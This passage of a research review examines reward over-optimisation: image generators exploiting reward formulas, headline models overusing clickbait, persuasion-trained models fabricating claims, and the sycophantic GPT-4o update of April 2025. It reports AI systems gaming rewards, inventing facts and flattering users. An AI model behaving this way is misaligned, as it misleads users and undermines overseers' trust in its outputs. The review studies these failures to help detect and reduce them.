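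ArtifactReward raised realism in every row of the table. It usually lowered the aesthetic grade somewhat, and in the HPS-trained 7B model that grade fell back to 0.582. The gains in realism would be more convincing if people had graded the pictures, because one vision-language model supplied the reward and another did the grading, and both may fail to detect the same faults.

### Learned rewards and checkable rewards

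Liang and colleagues report a similar contrast in diffusion models. When they trained on human preference scores, the pictures collapsed into recurring styles, colours and templates. When they trained on GenEval, the test of objects, colours and positions, the defects were usually more severe and could appear very early. The pictures contained the requested objects, but backgrounds became simpler or disappeared.

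The formulas that Liu and colleagues used for Flow-GRPO suggest why. For prompts that ask for a number of objects, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number requested and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number that the detector finds. A picture with three chairs instead of four scores 0.75, whatever surrounds the chairs. An empty background costs nothing, and it probably helps, because it leaves less for the detector to confuse with a chair.

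For prompts that ask for a sign with certain words, the reward is

$$r = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\, 0\right),$$

where $N_e$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that would correct the text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is now the length of the requested text. "ROOMZ" instead of "ROOMS" scores 0.8. The formula contains nothing about the rest of the picture, and large, plain letters are presumably the easiest for the software to read. This fits the gigantic text overlays that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes in models trained on such rewards.

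A checkable reward measures its target fairly accurately but measures almost nothing else. A preference model scores the whole image, though with errors. Ban and colleagues point out that it also misses things that seldom decide people's votes, such as whether every requested object is present.

The damage varies between models, even with the same reward. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) describes training two generators, each needing only a few steps per picture, with text accuracy as the only reward. Accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.85 on the first and from 0.49 to 0.89 on the second. On each generator, three of five general quality scores rose and two fell, but one score rose from 0.39 to 0.54 on the first and fell from 0.58 to 0.35 on the second.

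With a KL penalty, Liu and colleagues raised text accuracy from 59% to 92% without a decline in their general quality scores, although Liang and colleagues found that such a penalty mainly delays the defects. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, the quality scores held up but the variety of the pictures collapsed. Scores computed on one picture at a time cannot detect that loss, since each picture may look fine on its own.

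### What held-out scores detect

In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) adjusted the starting noise of a one-step version of Flux for up to 500 rounds to raise an aesthetic score on prompts about animals. Without a penalty on the noise, that score rose while two held-out scores, HPS and ImageReward, fell steadily, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artefacts. The model's parameters never changed, so such defects can't come only from the way training spreads a reward over denoising steps.

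In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on the CLIP score alone and tracked how four scores changed during training, relative to the original model. CLIP and ICT measure how well a picture matches its prompt, while HPS and HP estimate human preference.

| Score | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
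|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the target) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Over the first 200 steps, CLIP rose with almost no loss in HP. Over the last 100 steps, CLIP rose by 0.7 percentage points and HP fell by 3.4. ICT predicts human choices well, picking the preferred picture in 88% of test pairs, but it measures roughly the same thing as the target and rose with it. An analyst who had checked only ICT would therefore have seen steady improvement. A held-out score is most useful when it measures something the target leaves out.

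Average scores can also rise while some images get worse. Ba and colleagues compared the best CLIP-trained version with the original model on seven scores. Four averages rose, and the other three fell by less than 0.1%. But 9.1% of the new pictures were worse than the original model's on all of CLIP, ICT, HPS and HP, while 8.1% were better on all four.

A short training run may end before over-optimisation appears. When Liu, Yang and colleagues trained for 150 steps by backpropagating the reward's gradient, the held-out PickScore rose along with the target score. In the longer reinforcement learning run that inserted people, both scores also rose at first, but then PickScore stalled or fell.

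Held-out scores miss some of the same flaws as the scores used in training, as the 202 pairs show, so someone still has to look at the images. A capable model can do some of this checking. Ba and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of the early signs of collapse, and its judgements matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples.

### How far this applies to demand scores

None of these experiments trained a generator on bookings or sales. The closest is Khurana and colleagues' early work on likes, where pictures for some prompts resembled real ones less after training. An analyst working for a host would use the same optimisers with a different kind of score.

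A demand regression resembles a checkable reward because it measures a few attributes and ignores everything else. Feng and Xie steer their Airbnb pictures with two photo features, and neither is designed to detect a missing bed leg. Simplified rooms and distorted furniture are therefore realistic risks. Oversaturated colour is a risk only if the fitted regression predicts higher demand for it, which the analyst can check in advance from the coefficients.

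A reward model trained on clicks is closer to HPS or PickScore, but it predicts less accurately. Ba and colleagues suspect weak reward models are easier to exploit. On their test data, CLIP picks the preferred picture in 60% of pairs and HP does so in 88%, while JD.com's click model reached 58.6% on JD.com's own data. The comparison is rough, because chance alone mislabels many click pairs.

Small differences between scores are likely to be a bigger problem. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that CLIP and HPS each give nearly identical scores to different pictures for the same prompt. Group comparison magnifies these small differences, as with the four versions of the host's room, and the paper attributes scores that keep rising while the pictures get worse to this effect. Predicted occupancy probably varies even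 less between two pictures of one room, since price, location and rating are the same for both.

The analyst could use general image scores as held-out checks. Some of them would catch a distorted bed, but none would catch the invented window, because a bright, well-composed picture of the wrong room might score well on all of them.

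## What over-optimised text looks like

A language model writing the title and description for the host's listing can mention a window that doesn't exist as easily as an image model can add one to a picture. Invented details are easier to find in text, because a checker can compare each claim with a written source such as a product specification. Researchers who study over-optimised text have therefore counted false claims as well as stylistic defects.

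### Headlines trained on clicks

*Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned a headline generator on 32,487 A/B tests from the news site Upworthy, covering 150,817 versions. They also collected the articles' text.

In one test, a headline about what an execution costs a state drew 19 clicks from 3,017 showings. A headline for the same article about the execution of innocent people drew 26 clicks from 2,974. Sudhir attributes the 38% higher click rate to framing, but two equally good headlines would differ by at least this much in roughly a quarter of such tests.

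The standard method is DPO on pairs of winning and losing headlines. A recent abstract of *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that this raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Hyperbole increased and the vocabulary narrowed. According to Sudhir's slides, clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common, the model overused its five most frequent words, and words outside the 500 most common almost disappeared.

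Under the penalised objective, a small advantage in score can produce such a change. If headlines with "shocking" score $\Delta$ higher than the others, the optimum multiplies the odds of the word by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. Going from 0.7% to 43.7% multiplies the odds by 110, which requires $\Delta/\beta = 4.7$. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, $\Delta$ is 0.47, and under the Bradley–Terry model a headline with that lead wins about 62% of comparisons with the others.

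The KL penalty does not prevent this either, because overusing one word adds little KL divergence. The change in the frequency of "shocking" implies a KL divergence of at least 1.49, which is less than the 1.84 of best-of-16 selection.

Randomised tests make confounding a less likely explanation here than for "Happy Monday!", although other differences in wording could still explain why a headline won. Even if "shocking" did attract clicks, readers in the tests presumably saw the word only occasionally. A site that used it in 44% of its headlines would be far outside the data, and readers would probably stop responding to it.

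*Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) adds explanations to the training. A reasoning model reads small batches of headline pairs and generates possible reasons why the winners won, such as a curiosity gap, a protagonist, or details that matter to the audience. The researchers test how each hypothesis affects the quality of generated headlines across the training data, then use a search to pick the best combination. The generator receives the selected hypotheses as part of its input during fine-tuning. They influence the direction in which the generator moves, whereas $\beta$ limits only how far it moves.

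Across 23,437 tested headlines, human evaluators preferred this method's output in 38% of cases, standard fine-tuning's in 31.5%, and neither in 30.5%. Clickbait, hyperbole and vocabulary loss all decreased, although the training did not directly penalise any of them. None of the alternatives, which included hypotheses from human experts and a direct penalty on clickbait, improved every measure. The method's advantage was largest when training data were scarce, and Sudhir reports much better engagement results with a quarter of the tests.

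The engagement results are less certain than the reduction in clickbait. The evidence for them is a catchiness score in Sudhir's slides, on which the untrained model got only 12 to 25%, and the evaluators' preferences. Readers may dislike clickbait and still click on it, so neither measure shows that the new headlines would get more clicks, as the email subject lines in "Causal Alignment" did.

### Earlier and subtler cases

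Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) had met a cruder version of the problem years earlier. In *Clickbait?*, they trained a small network to distinguish heavily commented headlines on Tencent News, a Chinese site, from plain headlines written by a summarisation model. The network was right 65% of the time on 100 headlines labelled by people. They then used its score as the reward for reinforcement learning. One resulting headline, which scored 0.99996 out of 1, reads in translation "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction".

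Their remedy was to mix the reward with ordinary imitation of existing headlines:

$$L = (1-s)\,L_{\text{RL}} + s\,L_{\text{imitation}},$$

where $s$ is the network's score for the existing headline. If that headline is already sensational, the generator mostly copies it, and if it is dull, the generator mostly follows the reward. Because most existing headlines scored low, reinforcement learning made up about 76% of the mixture on average, and some unnatural phrases remained. The researchers removed them by dropping training headlines that scored below 0.1.

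Annotators judged 60.8% of the final system's headlines sensational, compared with 42.6% before the reward training and 57.8% of human-written headlines. They found the headlines about as fluent as before, and a standard measure of word overlap with the human-written headlines barely changed, from 34.5 to 34.3. For an article about black spots in photos from a Nikon camera, the system put "In Serious Trouble!" in front of the plain headline. Nobody rated whether such additions were fair to the article, and the overlap measure does not detect that kind of exaggeration.

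Optimisation can also shift the slant of a text. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, studied 13,508 articles from *The New York Times*. They had GPT-4o-mini rate how engaging and how politically polarising each was, and checked about 1,000 of the ratings against people's. The more engaging articles tended to be more polarising, even when the topic was the same. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite the articles to be more engaging, polarisation rose too, and it rose most where engagement did. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8b with DPO for engagement alone also increased polarisation.

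Training on both objectives raised engagement without a significant rise in polarisation. The model did this mainly by changing features such as provocative language, which affects polarisation much more than engagement. Because a model rated engagement, the results do not show how many readers would have clicked.

### Training on simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured what happens to truthfulness when language models compete for an audience. They trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

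For every training item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 characters. The characters came from a collection of short biographies, and one of the published examples is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate the version that most characters preferred and discards the other. The second, text feedback, also trains it to predict what each character thought of the two versions:

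$$L = -\ln p(m_y \mid a) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{20}\ln p(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2).$$

Here $a$ is the source text, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two versions, $m_y$ is the preferred one, $t_i$ is character $i$'s comment, and $\lambda$ is 1. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version and how often GPT-4o flagged a problem in the texts. "Invented figures" is what El and Zou call disinformation, which they define as numbers or quantitative claims that do not appear in the source.

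| Model and task | Wins, rejection | Wins, text feedback | Problem | Untrained | After rejection | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 56.3% | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | Populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | | | Invented figures | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
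| Llama, elections | 54.2% | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| | | | Invented figures | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Llama, social media | 52.8% | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| | | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

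The best-known result is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. One of the disinformation posts reported 80 deaths in a bombing, while the article it was based on gave the toll as at least 78. A sales pitch described a watch case as having a "silicone material" that the product description never mentioned.

Some of the study's summary figures pair results from different runs. The abstract places a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama with text feedback. The rejection fine-tuning run raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, and the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. The social media figures come from a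 single run.

Llama's invented figures on social media became less common while its share of wins rose, so competition for an audience does not always make a model less accurate. The fall in invented figures may be partly noise. El and Zou repeated the experiments with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The type of audience should not have affected the untrained models' rates of invented figures, yet Llama's was 7.78% in the first set of experiments and 5.86% in the second, and Qwen's was 1.66% and 2.70%.

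If 2.70% is closer to Qwen's usual rate, training raised invented figures by about 77%, not 189%. Qwen's 2.4-fold increase with rejection fine-tuning also suggests that 1.66% was low. That method imitates the winner of two versions, much like best-of-2 selection, which can at most double the probability of any text. Imprecise imitation could also explain some of the increase beyond double.

With the demographic audience, populist language and misrepresentation still increased for both models and both methods. The frequency of invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

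Most of the competitive gain cannot have come from invented figures. Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons after text feedback. Even if every post with an invented figure had won, the other 95% of posts would still have won at least 55.4% of the time. Removing the posts with invented figures would therefore probably have kept most of the gain.

El and Zou also checked the simulated result with 38 people, who saw pairs of product descriptions and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. The statistical test treats the 925 answers as independent, although they cover only 49 products. If the trained model's share of wins varied between products with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would double to about 3.3 points, making the result borderline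 significant. The participants could not compare the descriptions with the real products.

### Stronger pressure

El and Zou optimised only mildly, making one pass over a fixed set of winners. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) applied 100 steps of group-comparison reinforcement learning to models of similar or smaller size, using records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The model being trained acted as prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and another language model acted as juror. The reward was essentially the change in the juror's probability of conviction over three rounds of argument.

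Against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the prosecutor models with 4 and 8 billion parameters initially raised that probability by 49 and 37 points. After training, both raised it by 86 points. Fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The increase in fabrication carried over to other settings, including one in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house. The models had not been trained on that task, which is close to writing the host's description.

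Wei and colleagues then examined which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with large changes in the juror's belief, controlling for differences between cases and prompts. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change belief were among the strongest, as were some honest strategies, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish honest strategies from the others, so the models could learn whichever was easiest to find.

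Some of the fabrication was unintentional. When the researchers asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, models from later in training made more mistakes on the same claims. Training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. Combining guidance on honest strategies, a few clean examples and a penalty on dishonest ones worked better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

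The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its replies were too focused on pleasing the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes flattery as well as replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act impulsively.

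OpenAI trains such models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

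Changes that are harmless individually can add up, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a user describes a reckless business plan, and the reference model is equally likely to answer candidly or with praise. The combined reward gives the candid answer a lead of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the model is candid 99% of the time. If three changes each reduce the lead by 0.2, any one of them lowers the share of candid answers only to 95%, but all three together give praise a lead of 0.1 and lower the share of candid answers to 27%.

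Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the combined model looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, direct preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well. The same problem arose with ICT, the image score that rose along with CLIP.

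By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to offer an optional early testing phase for some releases, and to give more weight to hands-on testing and, when using feedback, to users' long-term satisfaction.

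The company published no figures for how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update. Its explanation of the cause is its own early assessment, and several changes took effect at once. This case is still the clearest of these in one respect, because the harm involved real users rather than a simulated audience.

### Clicks, simulated choices and ratings

In all three main cases, the score rewarded features that an audience responds to but did not measure whether the text was true or useful. The timing of the response explains much of this. An Upworthy reader clicks before reading the article, a simulated shopper never receives the product, and a ChatGPT user usually rates an answer before acting on it.

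Upworthy's clicks are the most reliable of the three signals, because they record what randomly chosen people did. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these clicks and tested it on 2,892 pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates. It picked the winner 86.5% of the time, compared with 58.6% for JD.com's image model, though JD.com's pairs were probably more closely matched. The rise of "shocking" is therefore hard to blame on noisy data alone, since clicks can measure curiosity accurately and still reward headlines that a publisher would not want.

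A simulated audience adds a second source of error, since the model may wrongly predict how people respond. When Jung and An simply asked the same Qwen model which headline it would click on, it was right 53.7% of the time, while the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time. The untrained Qwen model also favoured headlines phrased as questions, which actually reduce clicks. A generator trained on its choices would presumably write more of these headlines and lose readers. El and Zou's test with people suggests that simulated buyers are a better guide for sales pitches, but it covered only one model and one task.

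Ratings contain some information about usefulness because the user has read the answer. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user who is wrong about something may well prefer an answer that agrees with them, so ratings can reward the mistake.

Software can also find some of these faults more easily than others. An invented figure or a watch case wrongly described as silicone contradicts a written source, so a program can check for it before publication, as GPT-4o did for El and Zou. "Shocking" may be a fair description of any one article, so its overuse shows only across many headlines. Sycophancy is even harder to detect, because no document records what an honest answer to a user's private problem would have been.

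## Quadratic and bounded terms

Small amounts of brightness or strong headline wording can help, but a fitted score may keep rising with the amount long after customers stop responding. The analyst can change the score so that, past some point, adding more of the attribute no longer raises it. The simplest way is to add a squared term to the demand regression, as Feng and Xie do in the demand function inside their training loss.

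### How a squared term creates a peak

Suppose predicted log occupancy depends on one photo attribute $x$ through the term $b_1x$, with $b_1$ positive. Each extra unit of $x$ adds the same amount whatever the photo already looks like, so the highest score is always at the end of the scale, or wherever the generator can go no further. With a squared term the score becomes

$$b_1x + b_2x^2,$$

and its slope is $b_1+2b_2x$. If $b_2$ is negative, the slope shrinks as $x$ rises and reaches zero at

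$$x^* = -\frac{b_1}{2b_2}.$$

Beyond $x^*$ the score falls. A photo at distance $d$ from the peak, on either side, loses $|b_2|d^2$, so small misses cost little.

The squared term matters most under strong optimisation. Suppose the attribute is normally distributed across the reference model's pictures, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The solution of the penalised objective is then also normal, with mean

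$$\frac{m/s^2 + b_1/\beta}{1/s^2 + 2|b_2|/\beta}.$$

With $m=0.62$, $s=0.07$, $b_1=0.978$ and $b_2=-1.013$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean moves to 0.55 at $\beta=0.01$ and to 0.50 at $\beta=0.001$, close to the peak at 0.48. Without the squared term, the formula gives 1.10 and 5.41, both off the scale, so a real generator would be pushed to the upper limit. Even with the squared term, the standard deviation shrinks from 0.07 to 0.02 at $\beta=0.001$, so nearly every picture has the same reading.

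### The Airbnb and Amazon estimates

The two coefficients in that example are Feng and Xie's estimates for the aesthetic quality of Airbnb photos, based on 95,673 observations. An existing neural network, NIMA (Neural Image Assessment), rates each photo's attractiveness, and a second model rates the photo's uniqueness, meaning how far it departs from common patterns.

| Attribute | Linear coefficient | Squared coefficient | Peak | Predicted occupancy at 0, relative to peak | Predicted occupancy at 1, relative to peak |
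|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 0.978 | −1.013 | 0.48 | −21% | −24% |
| Uniqueness | 0.288 | −0.241 | 0.60 | −8% | −4% |

These percentages assume that both attributes run from 0 to 1. The paper's text describes rescaling them to that range, but the notes under its regression tables call them "standardized", which usually means a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The 0 to 1 range is more plausible because, if the attributes were standardised, a listing whose photo was one standard deviation less attractive than average would have 86% lower occupancy than an otherwise identical listing with an average photo.

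The outcome in the Amazon regression is the logarithm of sales rank. The best-selling product has rank 1, so a lower number means more sales, and a negative linear coefficient with a positive squared one means that sales are highest at an intermediate value. With 341,779 observations, the regression predicts the highest sales at a colourfulness of 0.53, a brightness of 0.24, a symmetry of 0.32 and an aesthetic quality of 0.49. At an aesthetic quality of 1, the predicted sales rank is about 2.2 times the rank at 0.49.

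Feng and Xie's printed formula for training on Amazon adds these terms to the similarity without reversing their signs. Under that formula, the highest-scoring picture would have no colour, full brightness, perfect symmetry and the maximum aesthetic rating. This may be only a notational error. Their evaluation, at least, must have used reversed signs, because with the printed signs the Utility-Aware Generator's demand score on Amazon could not exceed −0.34, and the published score is 1.278.

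### What the published demand scores contain

Feng and Xie's published Airbnb demand scores combine photo attributes with a similarity measure. The table extends the earlier calculation of the photo-attribute part to every model and both tasks, then adds each model's fidelity score, which measures similarity to the original listing photo.

| Task | Model | Photo part | Fidelity score | Sum | Published demand score |
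|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Stable Diffusion | 0.306 | 0.206 | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Editing | GPT-Image | 0.298 | 0.214 | 0.512 | 0.508 |
| Editing | Flux | 0.303 | 0.209 | 0.512 | 0.507 |
| Editing | Utility-Aware Generator | 0.301 | 0.225 | 0.526 | 0.521 |
| Generation | Stable Diffusion | 0.296 | 0.213 | 0.509 | 0.505 |
| Generation | DALL·E | 0.290 | 0.224 | 0.514 | 0.510 |
| Generation | Flux | 0.296 | 0.251 | 0.547 | 0.544 |
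| Generation | Utility-Aware Generator | 0.307 | 0.268 | 0.575 | 0.573 |

The sums are always slightly higher than the published scores, by at most 0.007. We would expect this error when using averages, because the average of a peaked curve lies below the curve's value at the average. A standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.07 in each attribute would produce gaps of this size.

So the published score is very probably the photo part plus the fidelity score, with a weight of one. The regression contains no similarity variable, so the booking data don't support that weight. In the editing task, the Utility-Aware Generator's photo part is below both Stable Diffusion's and Flux's, so its lead comes from the fidelity term. Fidelity may well be worth having, but the score gives no evidence that the edited photos would bring more bookings through the attributes in the demand function.

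The estimated inverted U peaks at a uniqueness of 0.60, so Flux, at 0.565, is closer to the peak than the generator, at 0.527. The paper nevertheless presents the generator's lower uniqueness as consistent with the inverted U, since the aim is a balanced level. The gap in uniqueness between the two changes log occupancy by only 0.001.

The highest possible photo part under this regression is 0.322. The edited pictures from all four models are already within 0.025 of it, so perfect optimisation could raise predicted occupancy by about 2.5% at most. A peaked score like this limits both how much a generator can exploit it and how much the host can gain.

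The squared terms had a larger effect on Amazon. The Utility-Aware Generator leads Flux by 0.119 in the demand score, and 0.088 of that comes from aesthetics, where its average of 0.713 is closer to the best value than Flux's 0.772. It also leads GPT-Image, even though GPT-Image's aesthetics average of 0.686 is closer still and the three photo attributes that the paper reports for each model slightly favour GPT-Image. Most of that lead must come from symmetry, the only attribute in the formula whose averages the paper doesn't report.

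### Does demand really fall past the peak?

A negative squared coefficient does not show that demand falls at high values, because the coefficient is also negative when demand keeps rising ever more slowly. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, point out that economists often accept a U or an inverted U when the squared term is significant and the estimated turning point lies within the data. They propose testing the slope at both ends of the range instead. For an inverted U, the slope must be significantly positive at the lowest value, $b_1+2b_2x_{\min}>0$, and significantly negative at the highest, $b_1+2b_2x_{\max}<0$. Equivalently, a confidence interval for the peak must lie wholly inside the range.

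Lind and Mehlum's example is the Kuznets curve, which proposes that inequality first rises and then falls as countries grow richer. In data on 29 countries, the linear and squared terms had t-values of 2.77 and 2.89, which seem clearly significant, but the downward slope at the rich end had a t-value of only 1.85, just significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Lind and Mehlum also checked seven articles in the *American Economic Review* and found that most claims of a U or inverted-U shape were fairly safe, though hardly any of the articles used an adequate test.

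The Airbnb estimates do well here. For aesthetics, the slope at 1 is $0.978-2(1.013)=-1.048$. The paper does not give the covariance of the two coefficients, but the slope's standard error is at most 0.198 for any covariance, so the slope is at least five standard errors below zero. For uniqueness, the slope at 1 is −0.194 with a standard error of at most 0.118, so the evidence for a negative slope is borderline in the worst case. The true standard error is probably much smaller, because errors in a linear and a squared coefficient usually offset each other when the attribute is always positive.

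The ends of the scale may be the wrong places to test the slope, though. If few photos have a uniqueness above 0.7, the slope at 1 is mostly an extrapolation, and the estimated slope at 0.7 is only −0.05. Lind and Mehlum suggest testing within a narrower interval when a researcher wants to be sure that the downturn is not marginal.

Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, raises a more basic objection, which is that this test is valid only if the true relationship is quadratic. Suppose log occupancy actually rose with the logarithm of photo quality, so that better photos always helped, and suppose photos were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The quadratic that fits this curve best is

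$$-3.33 + 8x - 5x^2,$$

which peaks at 0.8 and predicts 18% lower occupancy at 1. Its slope is 8 at the bottom and −2 at the top, so with enough data it would pass the test at both ends. A generator trained on it would hold back from the best photos for no reason.

Simonsohn explains how this happens in a later post, *Bending Over Backwards* (2025), about a study that reported an inverted U between workers' use of AI and their creativity. About 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the seven-point scale for AI use, and less than 10% were near the top. The quadratic fitted a steep rise among the many low users, and because it cannot level off and stay flat, it had to turn down at higher levels of use. When Simonsohn dropped the low users, the downturn among the high users disappeared, although their data had not changed.

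Photos could easily produce the same pattern. Dark, blurred pictures may strongly deter guests, while guests may barely distinguish a good photo from an excellent one. The estimated peak for aesthetics is near the middle of the scale. A false peak is more typical at 0.8 than there, but its position depends on how the photos are distributed along the scale.

Simonsohn's alternative fits one straight line to the low values of the attribute and another to the high values, and accepts a U only if the slopes have opposite signs and are both significant. Each line estimates the average slope in its region, which is meaningful whatever the shape of the true curve, even if the line fits the data poorly. An algorithm chooses the dividing point to strengthen the weaker line, even though this weakens the stronger one. In the creativity study, this test gave a p-value of 0.81. It produced about 20% false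 positives in one example where the noise differed between regions, but standard errors that allow for unequal noise fixed this. *Two Lines*, the journal version, reports that quadratic regressions can produce false positives 100% of the time in some scenarios.

For sellers that have no sales data, and so no estimate to test, Feng and Xie suggest that category managers set the coefficients from experience, including inverted U shapes for attributes such as brightness. The managers would then tune the overall weight through A/B tests or by reviewing samples. The peak of an inverted U set this way is an assumption, and only the A/B tests could correct it.

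### Peaks that move

Even if a peak is real, its location is uncertain. If the errors in the two coefficients were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.85 for the best uniqueness and from 0.39 to 0.57 for the best aesthetics. The intervals are probably narrower, for the reason given above, but the data may still not be precise enough to justify a generator that aims for a uniqueness of exactly 0.60.

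The best level of uniqueness also differs between listings. *Visual Uniqueness in Peer-to-Peer Marketplaces* (2025) found an inverted-U relationship between uniqueness and demand in 13 months of New York Airbnb data. It also found that properties with higher ratings or response rates benefited more from uniqueness. Using a single peak for all hosts would therefore set uniqueness too low for some and too high for others.

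In some parts of the market, the peak may turn into a trough. Taeuscher, Zhao and Lounsbury (2022), in *Categories and narratives as sources of distinctiveness*, studied the written descriptions of 159,343 Airbnb listings in 12 American markets, measuring demand by the price premium a listing could charge. In ordinary categories, such as townhouses, moderately distinctive descriptions did best. In unusual categories, such as houseboats, descriptions did best when they were either very similar to others in the category or very different from them. The researchers argue that a houseboat already stands out, so moderate distinctiveness adds little, while guests who look at houseboats are more likely to want something novel. If photos behave the same way, a formula fitted mainly to townhouses would steer a houseboat's pictures towards the worst point on the curve.

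Uniqueness also depends on other hosts' photos. If a platform moved every host's photo to a uniqueness of 0.60, photos that now count as moderately unusual would become ordinary, and the analyst would have to measure uniqueness and estimate its effect again.

### What a peak leaves open

The squared term stops the formula from rewarding higher and higher aesthetic scores, but many different pictures can have the same score. Feng and Xie's edited pictures average between 0.61 and 0.64, above the peak of 0.48, so the formula rewards a generator for lowering the score. Tasteful restraint would lower it, but so might blur, clutter or a distorted chair, and the formula gives the same credit for any of these that produce the same score.

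The formula still has no term for an invented window, but a peak can help a little. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis, once every counted attribute is at its peak, the optimiser no longer gains by sacrificing omitted attributes. But if the host's room is darker than the best brightness, inventing a window is still a good way to reach the peak, and reaching it honestly doesn't earn a higher score.

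### Ceilings and saturating scores

Neural reward models have no explicit terms to square, so developers usually transform the model's output. The crudest transformation is a ceiling, which replaces the score $r$ with $\min(r,c)$. The generator then gets no extra reward for scoring above $c$, but the capped score no longer distinguishes good outputs from excellent ones above that level.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of several transformations in training a language model with 2 billion parameters. The training used proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method in which a critic network learns to predict the reward. Lowering the ceiling reduced the proxy score but raised the share of answers that the judge, the language model DeepSeek-V3, preferred to the starting model's. The table gives results for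 the other transformations after one pass through the data. The win rate corrects for length, and the last column is the overall grade on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against starting model | MT-Bench grade |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
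| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
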